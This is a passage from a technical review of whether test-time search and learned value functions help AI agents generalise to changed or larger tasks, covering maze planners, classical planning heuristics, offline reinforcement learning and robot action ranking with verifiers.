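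New goals were harder to handle than new layouts. In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, MuZero succeeded 97.6% of the time on the ten tasks it was trained on, but only 26.5% of the time on new tasks. Q-learning's success rate fell from 85.2% to 6.8%. Searching further ahead can do little to solve this problem, because a model trained on the old tasks has not learned what is rewarded in the new ones. After further training on the new tasks, MuZero succeeded at them 94.1% of the time.

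### A new wall in a small maze

Even with an exact model, it can take a surprisingly long lookahead to overcome an outdated value function, as a small example shows.

For example, an agent might be in a ring-shaped corridor of 14 cells around the edge of a 4×5 grid. From its starting cell, it can reach the goal in five moves clockwise or nine anticlockwise. Reaching the goal in n moves is worth 0.9ⁿ, and the learned value function is correct for every cell. Then a new wall fills the fourth cell on the clockwise route. The agent can still move three cells clockwise, and if it walks into a wall, it stays where it is without penalty.

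The last open cell before the wall used to be two moves from the goal, so the old value function gives it a value of 0.9² = 0.81. It is now 12 moves from the goal, so its true value is 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28. The planner's model includes the wall, and the planner scores each plan of d moves by multiplying the old value of the cell where the plan ends by 0.9^d.

| Moves of exact lookahead | Best plan ending at the wall | Best plan along the detour |
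|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.387 |
| 4 | 0.531 | 0.387 |
| 5 | 0.478 | 0.387 |
| 6 | 0.430 | 0.387 |
| 7 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| 8 | 0.349 | 0.387 |

At four moves, the planner can already tell that the way is blocked. It still prefers to wait in front of the wall, since the old value function promises that the goal is only two moves away. Each extra move of lookahead reduces that promise by just 10%, and the detour doesn't look better until the search is eight moves deep. (At five or six moves, plans that step anticlockwise and then turn back to the wall score as well as those that go straight there, so the agent might dither.)

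In general, let D be the length of the detour, and let k be the distance from the blocked cell to the goal according to the old value function. Once the search depth d is large enough to reach the blocked cell, the plan that waits there scores γ^(d+k) and the detour scores γ^D. The detour scores higher when d is greater than D − k, for any γ. Longer detours therefore need deeper search, even if the wall is right next to the agent.

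Four moves of lookahead are enough if plans may not return to a cell they have already visited. Walking into the wall counts as a return, so no four-move plan fits into the blocked corridor. With four possible actions per move, an exhaustive search then covers at most 256 sequences instead of 65,536.

In MCTS, the policy's prior can cause a further delay. Suppose the old policy gives the anticlockwise move a prior of 5%, the PUCT exploration constant is 1, and an untried move starts with a value of 0. Suppose also that each visit to the clockwise corridor goes one move deeper than the last, with all the extra moves made at the wall. The corridor's average value then falls from 0.59 to 0.17 over 41 visits before search first tries the anticlockwise move. With a prior of 1%, this takes 156 visits, and with equal priors it takes only 3.

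The old value of the first anticlockwise cell, discounted by one move, is 0.48. The clockwise average falls below this after nine visits, so a search that had tried both directions at the start could have switched then. With the 5% prior, the search switches after 41 visits. That may be too late, because the program plays the move with the most visits. In a search of 64 visits, at most 23 would be left for the anticlockwise move, so the agent would set off towards the wall.

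### AlphaZero with an old network and a new map

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, studied this problem in 8×8 mazes. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. Two horizontal walls cross the maze, each with a hole on the left or the right. In layout LR, the upper wall has its hole on the left and the lower wall has its hole on the right. RL is the reverse. Tamassia and Böhmer trained agents in LR or RL and then moved the holes, including to the two layouts with both holes on the same side.

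The planner had an exact model of the new layout, but the policy and value network had been trained on the old one and received no further training. The network's only input was the agent's coordinates, so its value and move probabilities for each cell were exactly the same as before the walls moved. Search had to make all the corrections. Taking the lowest of several value estimates, which helped the simulated robots, would probably do little here, because networks trained in the old maze would tend to give the same outdated values.

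Tamassia and Böhmer's algorithm, Extra-Deep Planning (EDP), makes three changes to AlphaZero's search.

The first is to set the exploration constant C to zero. Search then always follows the action with the highest average value, and the prior no longer affects the choice. Tamassia and Böhmer argue that this helps in a changed environment because exploration spreads visits over many branches, none searched deeply enough to expose an outdated value. A greedy search follows one branch deeply, lowers its estimate, then moves to another. Their implementation tries each action from a state once before applying the selection rule, so even a greedy search samples the alternatives.

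EDP also keeps part of its search tree after each real move, whereas AlphaZero usually discards the tree and starts again. The part EDP keeps begins at the agent's new state, and if several branches begin there, it keeps the deepest. The lookahead can then grow over several real moves even if each move allows only a small search.

Finally, EDP blocks loops by removing from the tree any action that leads back to an earlier state on the same path. Comparing two states requires no learned estimate, so this test is reliable no matter how wrong the network is.

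Tamassia and Böhmer used 64 search visits per move in training and varied the number at test time. The reward was 0.95^t for reaching the goal in t moves and zero for failing to reach it within 100 moves. They trained ten networks and tested each with ten random seeds. They compared EDP with ordinary AlphaZero and with a version that keeps the old value function but uses an exploration rule that ignores the prior.

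EDP did better than both in every altered maze. The difference was largest when the layout was reversed, from LR to RL or from RL to LR. In those mazes, AlphaZero's scores stayed low even with relatively large searches, whereas EDP solved both with small ones. Ignoring the prior improved AlphaZero after some of the smaller changes, but it remained far behind EDP. The outdated value function was therefore a serious obstacle even without the outdated policy.

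The reversed mazes also differ in the length of the new route. If the holes are at the very ends of the walls, the shortest route takes 14 moves in LR and 28 in RL, so perfect play would score about 0.49 in LR and 0.24 in RL. An agent trained in LR and tested in RL has to cross the maze three times, and much of that route leads away from the states its old values favor.

To find out which changes mattered, Tamassia and Böhmer removed them one at a time in the two reversed mazes.

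| Version of EDP | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Exploration restored (C = 1, without the prior) | Clearly lower with small searches, less so with large ones |
| No reuse of the tree | A larger drop, which also shrinks as the search grows |
| No blocking of loops | Close to zero with searches of every size tested |

When loops were allowed, greedy search kept returning to cells that the old network overrated. Tamassia and Böhmer examined this by placing an agent trained in LR between the two walls of RL and building a 512-node tree. With loops allowed, visits concentrated towards the right, where the hole in the lower wall used to be, and the search never got past the wall. When loops were blocked, the search spread through the maze, reached the goal several times and then concentrated on the path to it. Blocking loops also helped more than a modest increase in depth in the small ring-shaped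 maze.

Greedy selection alone cannot explain EDP's success. Tamassia and Böhmer also tuned C for the two AlphaZero versions, which did best with values of 0 or 0.1 and so were already greedy or nearly so. Unlike EDP, these versions did not reuse the tree or block loops. The results suggest that the main problem in these mazes was how the search allocated its visits. A search of modest size could get around the old network's errors, even though they were never corrected.

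These mazes suit EDP because they have a single reward at the end and nothing happens by chance. The best route never needs to visit a cell twice, so blocking loops removes no good plan. If the agent could collect a reward repeatedly by going in a circle, blocking loops could remove the best plan. States described by continuous numbers, such as a robot's joint angles, hardly ever repeat exactly. EDP would have to treat states that are close enough as the same, and Tamassia and Böhmer have not tested how to choose that threshold. They also assume that the maze stays fixed once testing begins. If it kept changing, a reused tree could contain routes that no longer exist.

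## Planning puzzles larger than those seen in training

In classical planning, researchers can make a problem much larger without changing its rules, whereas the mazes with moved walls stayed 8×8. For example, a program can learn to rearrange 29 blocks and then be tested on 488. These conditions suit search unusually well because the model is exact and the program can check with certainty whether it has reached the goal. Even so, in a detailed 2026 test, adding search to a learned policy lowered the share of problems solved in eight of ten domains.

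### Domains and instances

In classical planning, a single agent that knows the complete state tries to reach a goal, and each action has only one possible result. Researchers describe each task in two parts. The domain lists the relations that can hold between objects and the types of action that change those relations. The instance adds the objects themselves, the starting state and the goal.

In Blocksworld, for example, a state is a list of facts such as "b3 is on b2" and "nothing is on b3". One type of action takes a block off another, but only if nothing is on the upper block. An instance might start with three blocks in a tower and have the goal of getting b1 onto b2. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

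A general policy solves any instance of a domain without search. A general heuristic estimates the remaining distance to the goal in any instance to guide a planner's search. Researchers train both on small instances and test them on larger ones. The relations and action types stay the same, so a failure on a larger instance must come from learned estimates that do not generalize to the new size, or from too little search to make up for them.

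Domains differ in how much there is to learn. In Blocksworld, a planner can put every block on the table and then build the towers, however many blocks there are. Nobody knows a comparable rule for Sokoban. Even deciding whether a Sokoban board has a solution is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially longer as boards grow.

### The cost of a bad heuristic

If a problem has finitely many states and best-first search never discards any of them, it will eventually examine every state it can reach. It will therefore find a plan if one exists, however bad the heuristic is. Researchers call such a search complete. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) points out that a bad heuristic can slow the search but cannot make the planner return an invalid plan.

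Search can take a very long time when the heuristic gives about the same estimate to every state for k steps, and so offers no guidance. If each state has four actions, search may have to examine all 4^k sequences before the estimates become useful again. That is 4,096 sequences at k = 6 and 16.8 million at k = 12, so doubling k squares the number of sequences. Larger puzzles often have more actions as well. With 20 actions per state, six steps without guidance allow 64 million sequences.

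These figures are upper limits, because different sequences often lead to the same state and a planner can remember which states it has seen. A lone walker on an open grid has 16.8 million possible sequences of 12 moves, but those sequences reach only 313 cells. Remembering states saves less when a puzzle has many boxes or blocks, because they can be arranged in a huge number of ways.

### A policy trained for the opposite task

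Shen, Trevizan and colleagues (2019), in *Guiding Search with Generalized Policies for Probabilistic Planning*, tested whether search could compensate for a badly trained policy. They combined MCTS with an action schema network, whose layers alternate between units for actions and units for facts. Actions of the same type share weights, so the same network can be applied to instances of any size. Shen and colleagues trained a network to take apart towers of 2 to 10 blocks, then tested it on the opposite task, stacking 5 to 20 loose blocks into a single tower.

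The network never succeeded on its own. In the combined search, each action's score includes a bonus of

M · π(a|s) / N(s,a),

where π(a|s) is the network's probability for the action, N(s,a) is its number of visits, and M sets how strongly the network influences the search. With M at 10, the search solved nearly all instances of up to 17 blocks. With M at 50 the limit was 15 blocks, and with M at 100 it was 11.

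The formula suggests why a larger M did more harm. A needless move in Blocksworld typically adds two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. If the network gives such a move a 90% probability, the bonus stays above 2 for about 45 visits when M is 100, but for only 4 when M is 10. The search can waste this many visits at every state in the tree.

Without the network, the same search solved almost every instance of up to 20 blocks, so the learned policy only hindered it here. The estimates at the leaves came from the additive heuristic, a standard formula based on a simplified task in which facts never stop being true. Training had not affected this formula, so search could use its more reliable estimates to correct the policy. A program whose policy and value function both come from the same training has no such independent estimates.

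The reverse happened in CosaNostra Pizza, a delivery task that involves chance. The driver passes a row of toll booths on the way to a customer and again on the way back. Driving through without paying saves a step, but the operator may then crush the car on its return. After training on one to five booths, the network solved every instance with up to 15. Search without the network reliably solved only instances with two or three booths, because the additive heuristic uses a simplified task that leaves out the second trip past each booth. Adding the network's bonus to the search raised this limit to four.

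Search matched the network only when it followed the network's most likely actions from each leaf until the delivery ended. It then also solved every instance, but with four booths it took 55 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for the network alone. If a policy already generalises, search with a worse evaluation can harm its decisions, and even with a good evaluation, search may take longer without improving them.

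### Longer proofs and noisy values

Czechowski and colleagues trained Subgoal Search on INT proofs of 10 steps and tested it on longer ones. They report that it generalised better than a policy that imitates proofs without searching. From this result, they suggest that search delivers out-of-distribution generalisation. But the policy lacked both search and subgoals, so the comparison does not show how much search contributed by itself. The follow-up, *Fast and Precise* (2022), lets the distance to the subgoals vary and also reports strong generalisation on these proofs.

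Their other experiments suggest how subgoals might make search less sensitive to value errors. One used an artificial six-dimensional grid with ten positions along each dimension. The value function was the negative distance to the goal plus random noise, and each search could examine up to 500 states.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Success, single steps | Success, subgoals up to four steps away |
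|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 14.2% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 98.3% |

A single step changes the true value by only 1, which is hard to detect under noise of 10, while a good subgoal changes it by 4. However, the test favours subgoals because the simulated generator always included the best available one. The noise was also independent from state to state, so the test leaves out errors that neighbouring states share.

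Real value functions also had this problem. In Sokoban, the estimates for nearby states at the same distance from the solution had a standard deviation of 2.43, but moving one step closer raised the estimate by only 1.34 on average. In 64% of cases, at least one nearby state that was no closer to the solution scored higher than the best next state. When Czechowski and colleagues compared the nearby states with states four steps closer, the figure fell to 29%.

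However, subgoals weaken the guarantee that search will find a solution. The search considers only the states that a learned generator proposes. In Sokoban, 17% of these were farther from the solution than the starting state, and another 5% were positions from which no solution was possible. If the generator leaves out a subgoal that the search needs, more computation may not help, and Czechowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss solutions. The exact check still rules out false solutions.

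### Learning a heuristic that fits any size

*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) keeps ordinary single-step actions and uses a value function that can handle any number of objects. Its method, Generalized Search for Planning (GSP), learns Q-values with a relational graph neural network.

The network gives each object a list of 32 numbers, all zero at first. For every fact in the state or the goal, such as "b3 is on b2", a small network combines the lists of the objects involved and produces a message for each of them. These messages update the objects' lists, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Facts of the same type share one small network, so adding blocks requires no new weights. Each available action is also an object in the graph, linked to the objects it would affect. The network calculates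 Q(s,a) from the action's final list and a summary of all the lists.

GSP trains this network on its own searches. Every step costs 1, so h(s,a) = −Q(s,a) is the estimated number of steps to the goal, starting with action a. The search is weighted A*, which always expands the state and action with the lowest value of

d(s) + 2·h(s,a),

where d(s) is the number of steps taken to reach s. Ordinary A* would leave out the factor of 2, which gives the estimate more weight than the steps already taken.

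The states and actions that search expands become the training data. The usual target for Q is −1 plus the highest Q-value in the next state. If search has found a plan through that state and action, GSP instead uses

y = max{R, −1 + max Q(s′,a′)},

where R is minus the number of steps that the plan still needed. If the plan needed 12, for example, the target cannot fall below −12, however pessimistic the network is about the next state. Actions that lead to dead ends get a fixed penalty. As the heuristic improves, the search can solve harder training instances, which provide better data in turn. The method selects most often those instances that it can solve only with detours.

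In the Spanner domain, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, picking up spanners to tighten nuts at the end. Without the targets from completed plans, the average share of Spanner test instances that the policy solved fell from 97% to 36%.

### Results with and without search

The main tests used ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each had 70 instances for training, 30 for choosing the best network and 90 for testing. Aichmüller and colleagues used the trained network both as a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value and as a heuristic for weighted A*. Each attempt was limited to 10,000 node expansions and one hour. The table compares both methods with LAMA, an established planner that searches with hand-designed heuristics and does not learn. Sizes are numbers of objects, or grid dimensions for Floortile and Sokoban.

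| Domain | Largest size, training | Largest size, test | Policy alone | With search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 488 | 100% | 79% | 61% |
| Childsnack | 51 | 1,326 | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Ferry | 25 | 1,461 | 87% | 77% | 78% |
| Floortile | 9×3 | 34×28 | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| Miconic | 21 | 681 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Rovers | 28 | 596 | 24% | 11% | 79% |
| Satellite | 27 | 596 | 61% | 33% | 100% |
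| Sokoban | 11×11 | 99×99 | 14% | 32% | 44% |
| Spanner | 28 | 833 | 100% | 27% | 33% |
| Transport | 34 | 453 | 73% | 57% | 77% |

Averaged over the ten domains, the policy solved 62% of the instances and the search 47%. In Blocksworld, the policy solved every test instance, including one with 488 blocks. Search helped only in Sokoban and in Floortile, where robots paint a grid and cannot cross painted tiles. In both domains, an early mistake can make the goal unreachable.

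Search failed mainly on the longer problems. In Spanner, the plans it found averaged 14 steps, compared with 216 for the policy. In Satellite, the averages were 18 and 134.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to search because the table shows the best of five training runs, and Aichmüller and colleagues selected both the run and the version of the network by how well the network solved the validation instances without search. But the policy alone also did better on average over the five runs, with 83% against 72% with search in Blocksworld, and 92% against 67% in Ferry.

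Aichmüller and colleagues also trained the same type of network in the style of AlphaZero, using MCTS instead of weighted A*, and tested it as a policy. It solved 73% of the Spanner instances, but at most 31% in any other domain and none in six. MCTS chooses one move at a time and may rarely find a distant goal, whereas weighted A* can return to any state it has generated. They acknowledge that a larger search budget might have improved the AlphaZero version.

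### Good choices within a state, poor comparisons between states

Aichmüller and colleagues give two reasons why search did worse than the policy. The first is the number of actions. In the hardest instance of Childsnack, a sandwich-making task, the planner can choose among more than 46 million actions in the starting state.

The second reason is that the policy and the search use the Q-values differently. The policy only compares actions within one state, and the network processes these actions together in a single graph, which helps it rank them. Weighted A* also has to compare actions across the states on its list. As the instances grew, the Q-values became unreliable for comparisons across states sooner than for comparisons within one state. The Atari agent had a similar weakness in Breakout, where it chose well within a familiar frame but misjudged the frames that followed.

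Suppose a simplified puzzle has ten actions in each state, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, and the goal is 500 steps away. The network has trained only on goals within 100 steps. In every distant state, it estimates 100 steps to the goal for the best action and 100.3 for each of the other nine. A policy that picks the action with the lowest estimate therefore chooses correctly every time.

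Weighted A* gives the best first action a score of 200 and the other nine a score of 200.6. After the best action, the best second action scores 1 + 200 = 201, which is worse than 200.6, so the search tries the other nine first actions before continuing. The same happens at every level, so the search examines all sequences of one length before any longer ones. The first three levels take 1,110 expansions and the fourth would take another 10,000, so the budget runs out within four steps of the start.

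In this example, the search could succeed by ignoring the number of steps already taken, as greedy best-first search does. That would not help if the errors in the estimates varied by several steps from state to state. The policy would be unaffected as long as all the actions in a state shared the same error, but the search would keep returning to states whose estimates were too low. Aichmüller and colleagues tested greedy best-first search on the puzzles described below but report no results for it on the competition domains.

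The learned heuristic could still guide search very well. In Blocksworld, search with the learned heuristic expanded 29 nodes on average, exactly the average length of its plans. The same search with the FF heuristic, another standard formula based on the simplified task, expanded 2,159. These averages cover only the instances solved with both heuristics. Search solved more instances with the learned heuristic than with FF in five domains and fewer in the other five.

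Removing duplicate states and actions may reduce the problem of too many actions. Distincter, a planner that uses a learned heuristic and prunes states and actions that look equivalent, solved 71% of the Childsnack instances, the best result for that domain. Blocking loops in mazes helps in a similar way, but Distincter's tests for equivalence are only approximate.

In Rovers and Satellite, the limitation came from the network's design. A graph network of this kind cannot distinguish two objects whose surroundings look the same after its rounds of message passing, even if the plan depends on the difference, and more training does not change this. LAMA, which uses no such network, solved 79% of the Rovers instances and all of the Satellite instances.

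### Smaller puzzles with a larger search budget

Search was far more useful on puzzles that were new but hardly larger than those in training. Aichmüller and colleagues tested GSP on small Sokoban boards, The Witness (drawing a path through a grid), the 5×5 sliding-tile puzzle, and PushWorld, a Sokoban-like game with larger shapes. In PushWorld, they trained on computer-generated Level 0 puzzles and also tested on human-designed Level 1 puzzles.

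| Puzzle | Test instances | Solved by policy alone | Solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 10×10 with four boxes | 1,000 | 681 | 1,000 |
| The Witness, 5×5 | 1,000 | 667 | 1,000 |
| Sliding tiles, 5×5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| PushWorld, Level 0 | 200 | 93 | 200 |
| PushWorld, Level 1 | 63 | 5 | 48 |

The Level 1 result is the best evidence for search in an unfamiliar setting, because the policy had almost completely failed there. The search expanded about a thirtieth as many nodes as LAMA, although LAMA solved more puzzles (60). These tests allowed 100,000 expansions and five hours per puzzle, which is ten times the expansions and five times the hours allowed in the competition tests. The two sets of results therefore differ because of these limits as well as the size of the problems.

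In the sliding-tile puzzle, GSP learned nothing because its searches never found a solution during training. Other methods that increased their search budget after each failure eventually found solutions, learned from them and solved all 1,000 test puzzles. A method that learns from successful searches needs some initial successes, and search with an untrained heuristic may not find any.

Each expansion was also slow. Search took 22 seconds to solve a Sokoban board with an average of 207 expansions, or about a tenth of a second each. At that rate, the 4,096 sequences from the earlier calculation would take about seven minutes, and the 16.8 million would take more than 19 days. An older weighted A* solver with a simpler network also solved every board, expanding 3,298 nodes per board in 23 seconds. A more accurate heuristic reduces the number of expansions, but some or all of the time saved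 is lost if the heuristic takes longer to calculate.

### Heuristics written as computer programs

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write each heuristic as a Python function. The model received a description of the domain, its smallest and largest training instances, and example heuristics for two other domains. It wrote 25 candidates per domain, and the planner kept the one that solved the most training instances. The planner then ran this function during search without calling the language model again.

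For Blocksworld, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, wrote a function that estimates the length of the shortest plan. For each block mentioned in the goal that is in the wrong place, the function adds 1, plus 2 for every block above it. The total can be an overestimate, but the function works the same way for 5 blocks or 500. A neural network's estimates are not guaranteed to keep their scale in larger instances.

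Corrêa and colleagues tested the functions on eight of the ten competition domains, with 90 test instances each. They ran greedy best-first search with 30 minutes per instance and 8 GiB of memory. The table gives the number of instances solved. The last two columns come from a much faster planner written in C++. "Learned from graphs" is a heuristic trained separately for each domain on patterns in the graph of facts.

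| Domain | FF, Python | Written by R1, Python | Additive, C++ | Learned from graphs, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 66 | 44 | 72 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 22 | 29 | 31 |
| Floortile | 10 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 32 | 33 | 37 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 | 33 | 38 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 | 30 | 73 |
| Transport | 29 | 59 | 51 | 28 |
| Total of 720 | 243 | 373 | 324 | 371 |

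R1's heuristics solved 130 more instances than FF in the same planner. They also solved 49 more than the additive heuristic, which was the best of the six traditional heuristics in a faster planner. Nearly all of the gain over FF came from Blocksworld, Spanner, Transport and Miconic. Some of the gain came from speed instead of better guidance. In Rovers, R1's heuristic needed more expansions than FF but solved more instances because it was quicker to calculate.

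Language models can also write heuristics for use in any domain. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) compared such heuristics with 19 existing ones on 720 competition instances from domains not used to develop the new heuristics. It reports that the new heuristics matched or beat the best hand-designed ones. No heuristic in the comparison solved more than 368 instances, about half of the total.

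Results are better when the domain supplies more structure. In hierarchical planning, the domain includes methods for breaking a large task into smaller ones. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) tested 180 such problems in seven domains. A fixed choice of heuristics written by language models solved 143. Two existing heuristics in the same planner solved 132 and 130, and failed on the largest instances of each domain. Choosing the best candidate for each problem after seeing the results raised the number to 155, but a planner could not make that choice in advance.

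Some domains remain difficult for almost every learned heuristic. *Revisiting Landmarks* (2025) describes a method that learns, from five small instances, which facts must become true on the way to a goal. It generalised best when it found a loop, a sequence of such facts that repeats for each additional object, but it still solved few of the larger instances in Floortile or in Barman, a domain about mixing drinks. In Sokoban, a graph network that *Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning* (2023) trained for use across domains did no better than search without a heuristic. Even R1's heuristic, written specifically for Sokoban, solved only 30 of the 90 test boards. A heuristic that just counts the goals not yet achieved solved 42 in the C++ planner.

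## Robots that use a value function to choose among proposed actions

In the shallowest kind of search, a policy proposes several actions in the current state, a value function scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. This needs no model to predict later states. The value function only has to compare actions within one state, which Aichmüller and colleagues' networks still did well in puzzles far larger than those in training. However, the robot has no exact rewards or exact check to rely on. In an unfamiliar state, ranking the actions helps only if the values are right in some of the cases where the policy is wrong.

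### Where learning from recordings goes wrong

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is about offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out its own actions. Researchers usually blamed its failures on inaccurate values. Park and colleagues considered two other possible causes, a poor method of turning the values into a policy and the policy's mistakes in states it meets only at test time.

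To separate value errors from the method of deriving the policy, they trained the value function first and the policy afterwards, and varied the amount of data for each. If more policy data raises the score and more value data does not, the policy is what holds the program back. In 15,488 training runs on eight simulated tasks, they compared three ways of using the values:

- Weighted copying trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that have high values.
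- Direct maximisation adjusts the policy towards actions with higher values, while keeping it close to the recordings.
- Ranking draws up to 64 actions from a policy that imitates the recordings, and takes the one with the highest value.

The table gives scores for four of the tasks, averaged over all amounts of data. The values come from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from actions in the recordings.

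| Task | Weighted copying | Direct maximisation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, running | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, running | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |

Direct maximisation did about as well as weighted copying, or better, in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. The method for deriving the policy often mattered more than the method for learning the values, so weighted copying had not used all the useful information in the value function.

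To study unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues measured the average squared distance between the policy's action and an expert's in three sets of states: training states, held-out states from the same recordings, and states the policy reached when it ran. They then let the agents continue training by interacting with six tasks. In many of the tasks, this error fell in the states the policy reached but stayed flat in the other two sets. The error in the states the policy reached was also the best predictor of the score.

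Park and colleagues conclude that the policy's behaviour in new states is often the main bottleneck. The evidence about the value function is less clear, because the extra training updated it as well as the policy, and they did not measure its errors in the new states. Distance from an expert's actions can also be misleading when several different actions are equally good.

### Two corrections at test time

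If the values are still useful where the policy fails, a program can use them to correct the policy while it acts. On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) moves the policy's action a short way in the direction that raises its value fastest:

a ← a + β · ∇ₐQ(s,a).

For example, let the action be a single number a with value −(a − 3)², so that 3 is the best action. If the policy outputs 2 and β is 0.25, OPEX changes the action to 2.5. But if the value function wrongly puts the peak at 1, OPEX changes the action to 1.5, which is worse than leaving it at 2.

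The other correction, test-time training (TTT), keeps training the policy on the recordings and on the states it meets during the test. This training moves the policy towards actions with higher values and penalises large departures from the original policy. Both methods leave the value function frozen.

On eight tasks, with eight runs each, OPEX and TTT did better than both the original policy and ranking in many cases, often by a wide margin. The frozen value function must have contained information that the policy had not used. But the original policy was trained by weighted copying, which Park and colleagues had already found to use the values poorly. The corrections may have repaired that weakness in both familiar and unfamiliar states, so the gains do not show that values generalise better than policies.

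### Ranking fifty actions on a real robot

*Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) used a real robot arm to test ranking proposed actions with a value function. The policy was Octo, an open-source network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Octo often attempted the right task but gripped objects badly, or released them too early or too late.

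Value-Guided Policy Steering (V-GPS) uses a separate value network trained on about 45,000 recorded demonstrations from one type of robot and 130,000 from another. Each step of a demonstration earns −1 except the last three, which earn 0, so an action has a high value if it should lead to success soon. To avoid overestimating actions that are not in the recordings, the training method, Cal-QL, also lowers their values, but stops once they fall to the value of a reference policy.

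At every step, Octo proposed 50 actions and the robot carried out the one with the highest value. Nakamoto and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method on two tasks per scene.

| Scene | What was new | Octo alone | With ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Combinations of objects | 9 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| B | Combinations of objects, and a table one inch lower | 13 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| C | Combinations of objects, and an unseen tabletop | 7 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
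| All | | 29 of 120 (24%) | 53 of 120 (44%) |

The success rate doubled in the scene with the unseen tabletop, so the values were still useful there. Much of the gain came from better timing. For example, when the robot had to put a mushroom on a cloth, the value function gave higher values to keeping the gripper closed until the mushroom was over the cloth. *DiVeR* (2026) notes that in routine states the proposed actions are nearly alike, so the choice hardly matters. Ranking can therefore make a large difference by changing only a few critical decisions.

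These changes to the scene are modest, and Nakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that V-GPS has limited ability to handle completely unseen objects and instructions. In simulation, ranking the proposed actions raised the average success of all five policies they tried, but they chose the number of proposals and the selection rule separately for each policy after seeing the results.

### A good action ranked low, and one never proposed

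Suppose a robot that has never handled a hammer has to lift one. Of 50 proposed grasps, 5 are on the handle and succeed 80% of the time, and 45 are on the head and succeed 20% of the time. Picking a proposal at random succeeds 26% of the time. The value function was trained on compact objects, so it scores grasps on the head 0.6 and grasps on the handle 0.4. If the robot picks the grasp with the highest score, it always chooses the head and succeeds only 20% of the time. More proposals would not help, because the handle would still score lower.

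V-GPS can also sample an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). In this example, the robot would pick a handle grasp 1.5% of the time with β at 0.1 and 8% of the time with β at 1. As β grows, the success rate approaches the original 26% but never exceeds it, so a larger β can only reduce the harm from a reversed ranking.

The other failure occurs before the value function ranks any actions. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws a few actions from the policy, fits a normal distribution to their movements and samples many new movements from it. The actions drawn from the policy also determine, by majority vote, whether the gripper opens or closes, and every candidate gets the same setting. Suppose the robot is holding an object and should keep the gripper closed, but each action drawn from the policy has an 80% chance of opening it. At least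 one of five such actions will keep it closed 67% of the time, but a majority will do so only 6% of the time. In the other 94% of cases, every candidate opens the gripper, so the robot would drop the object even if the value function ranked the candidates perfectly.

Ranking the policy's own actions avoids the vote, but the policy still has to propose the right action. If each proposal has a 0.1% chance of being right, 50 proposals include a right one only about 5% of the time. According to *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026), policies trained on a single task can become almost deterministic, so extra proposals add almost no new options to rank. The paper's remedy is to stop training early, which may leave a weaker policy. *RoVer* (2025) instead expands each of the policy's actions into several candidates.

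Nakamoto and colleagues tested how much their method depends on the policy, Octo, and on the value function that ranks its proposed actions. In a simulated task, putting an eggplant in a basket, Octo succeeded 49% of the time alone and 84% when the value function ranked its proposals. Success stayed at 49% when the robot chose among Octo's proposals at random, and was zero when the value function ranked randomly generated actions instead.

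### Whether rankings generalise better than policies

In most recent work, a network ranks actions proposed by a vision-language-action model, a large network that, like Octo, takes images and an instruction and produces movements. The ranking network is usually called a verifier. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the field, also uses the term for value functions such as V-GPS's. These verifiers are learned, so they can be wrong, unlike the exact checks in planning puzzles.

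RoboMonkey's verifier has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 20 million pairs of actions. In each pair, the action closer to a human demonstrator's counted as better, so the verifier estimates similarity to a demonstration, not future reward. RoboMonkey combines this verifier with OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, and was tested on four real-world tasks with unfamiliar instructions, objects or distractions. It succeeded in 60% of 40 trials, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone and 30% for OpenVLA with V-GPS. On familiar tasks in simulation, its advantage over OpenVLA was only 9 percentage points.

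Kwok and colleagues infer that their verifier is much less sensitive to unfamiliar conditions than the policy. They appeal to the intuition that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. But V-GPS also checks actions, and it did no better than the policy on the same tasks. The verifier's size and training may have mattered more than the fact that it ranks actions instead of producing them.

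A fairer comparison would give both approaches the same data. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*. They added many rewordings of each instruction to a set of robot recordings, then used the result to train either the policy π₀ further or a verifier called CoVer. CoVer learns to match an image and instruction with the action paired with them in the data, treating the other actions in the training batch as wrong. At test time, a language model that can process images rewords the instruction in eight ways, π₀ proposes five actions for each, and CoVer chooses a wording and then an action.

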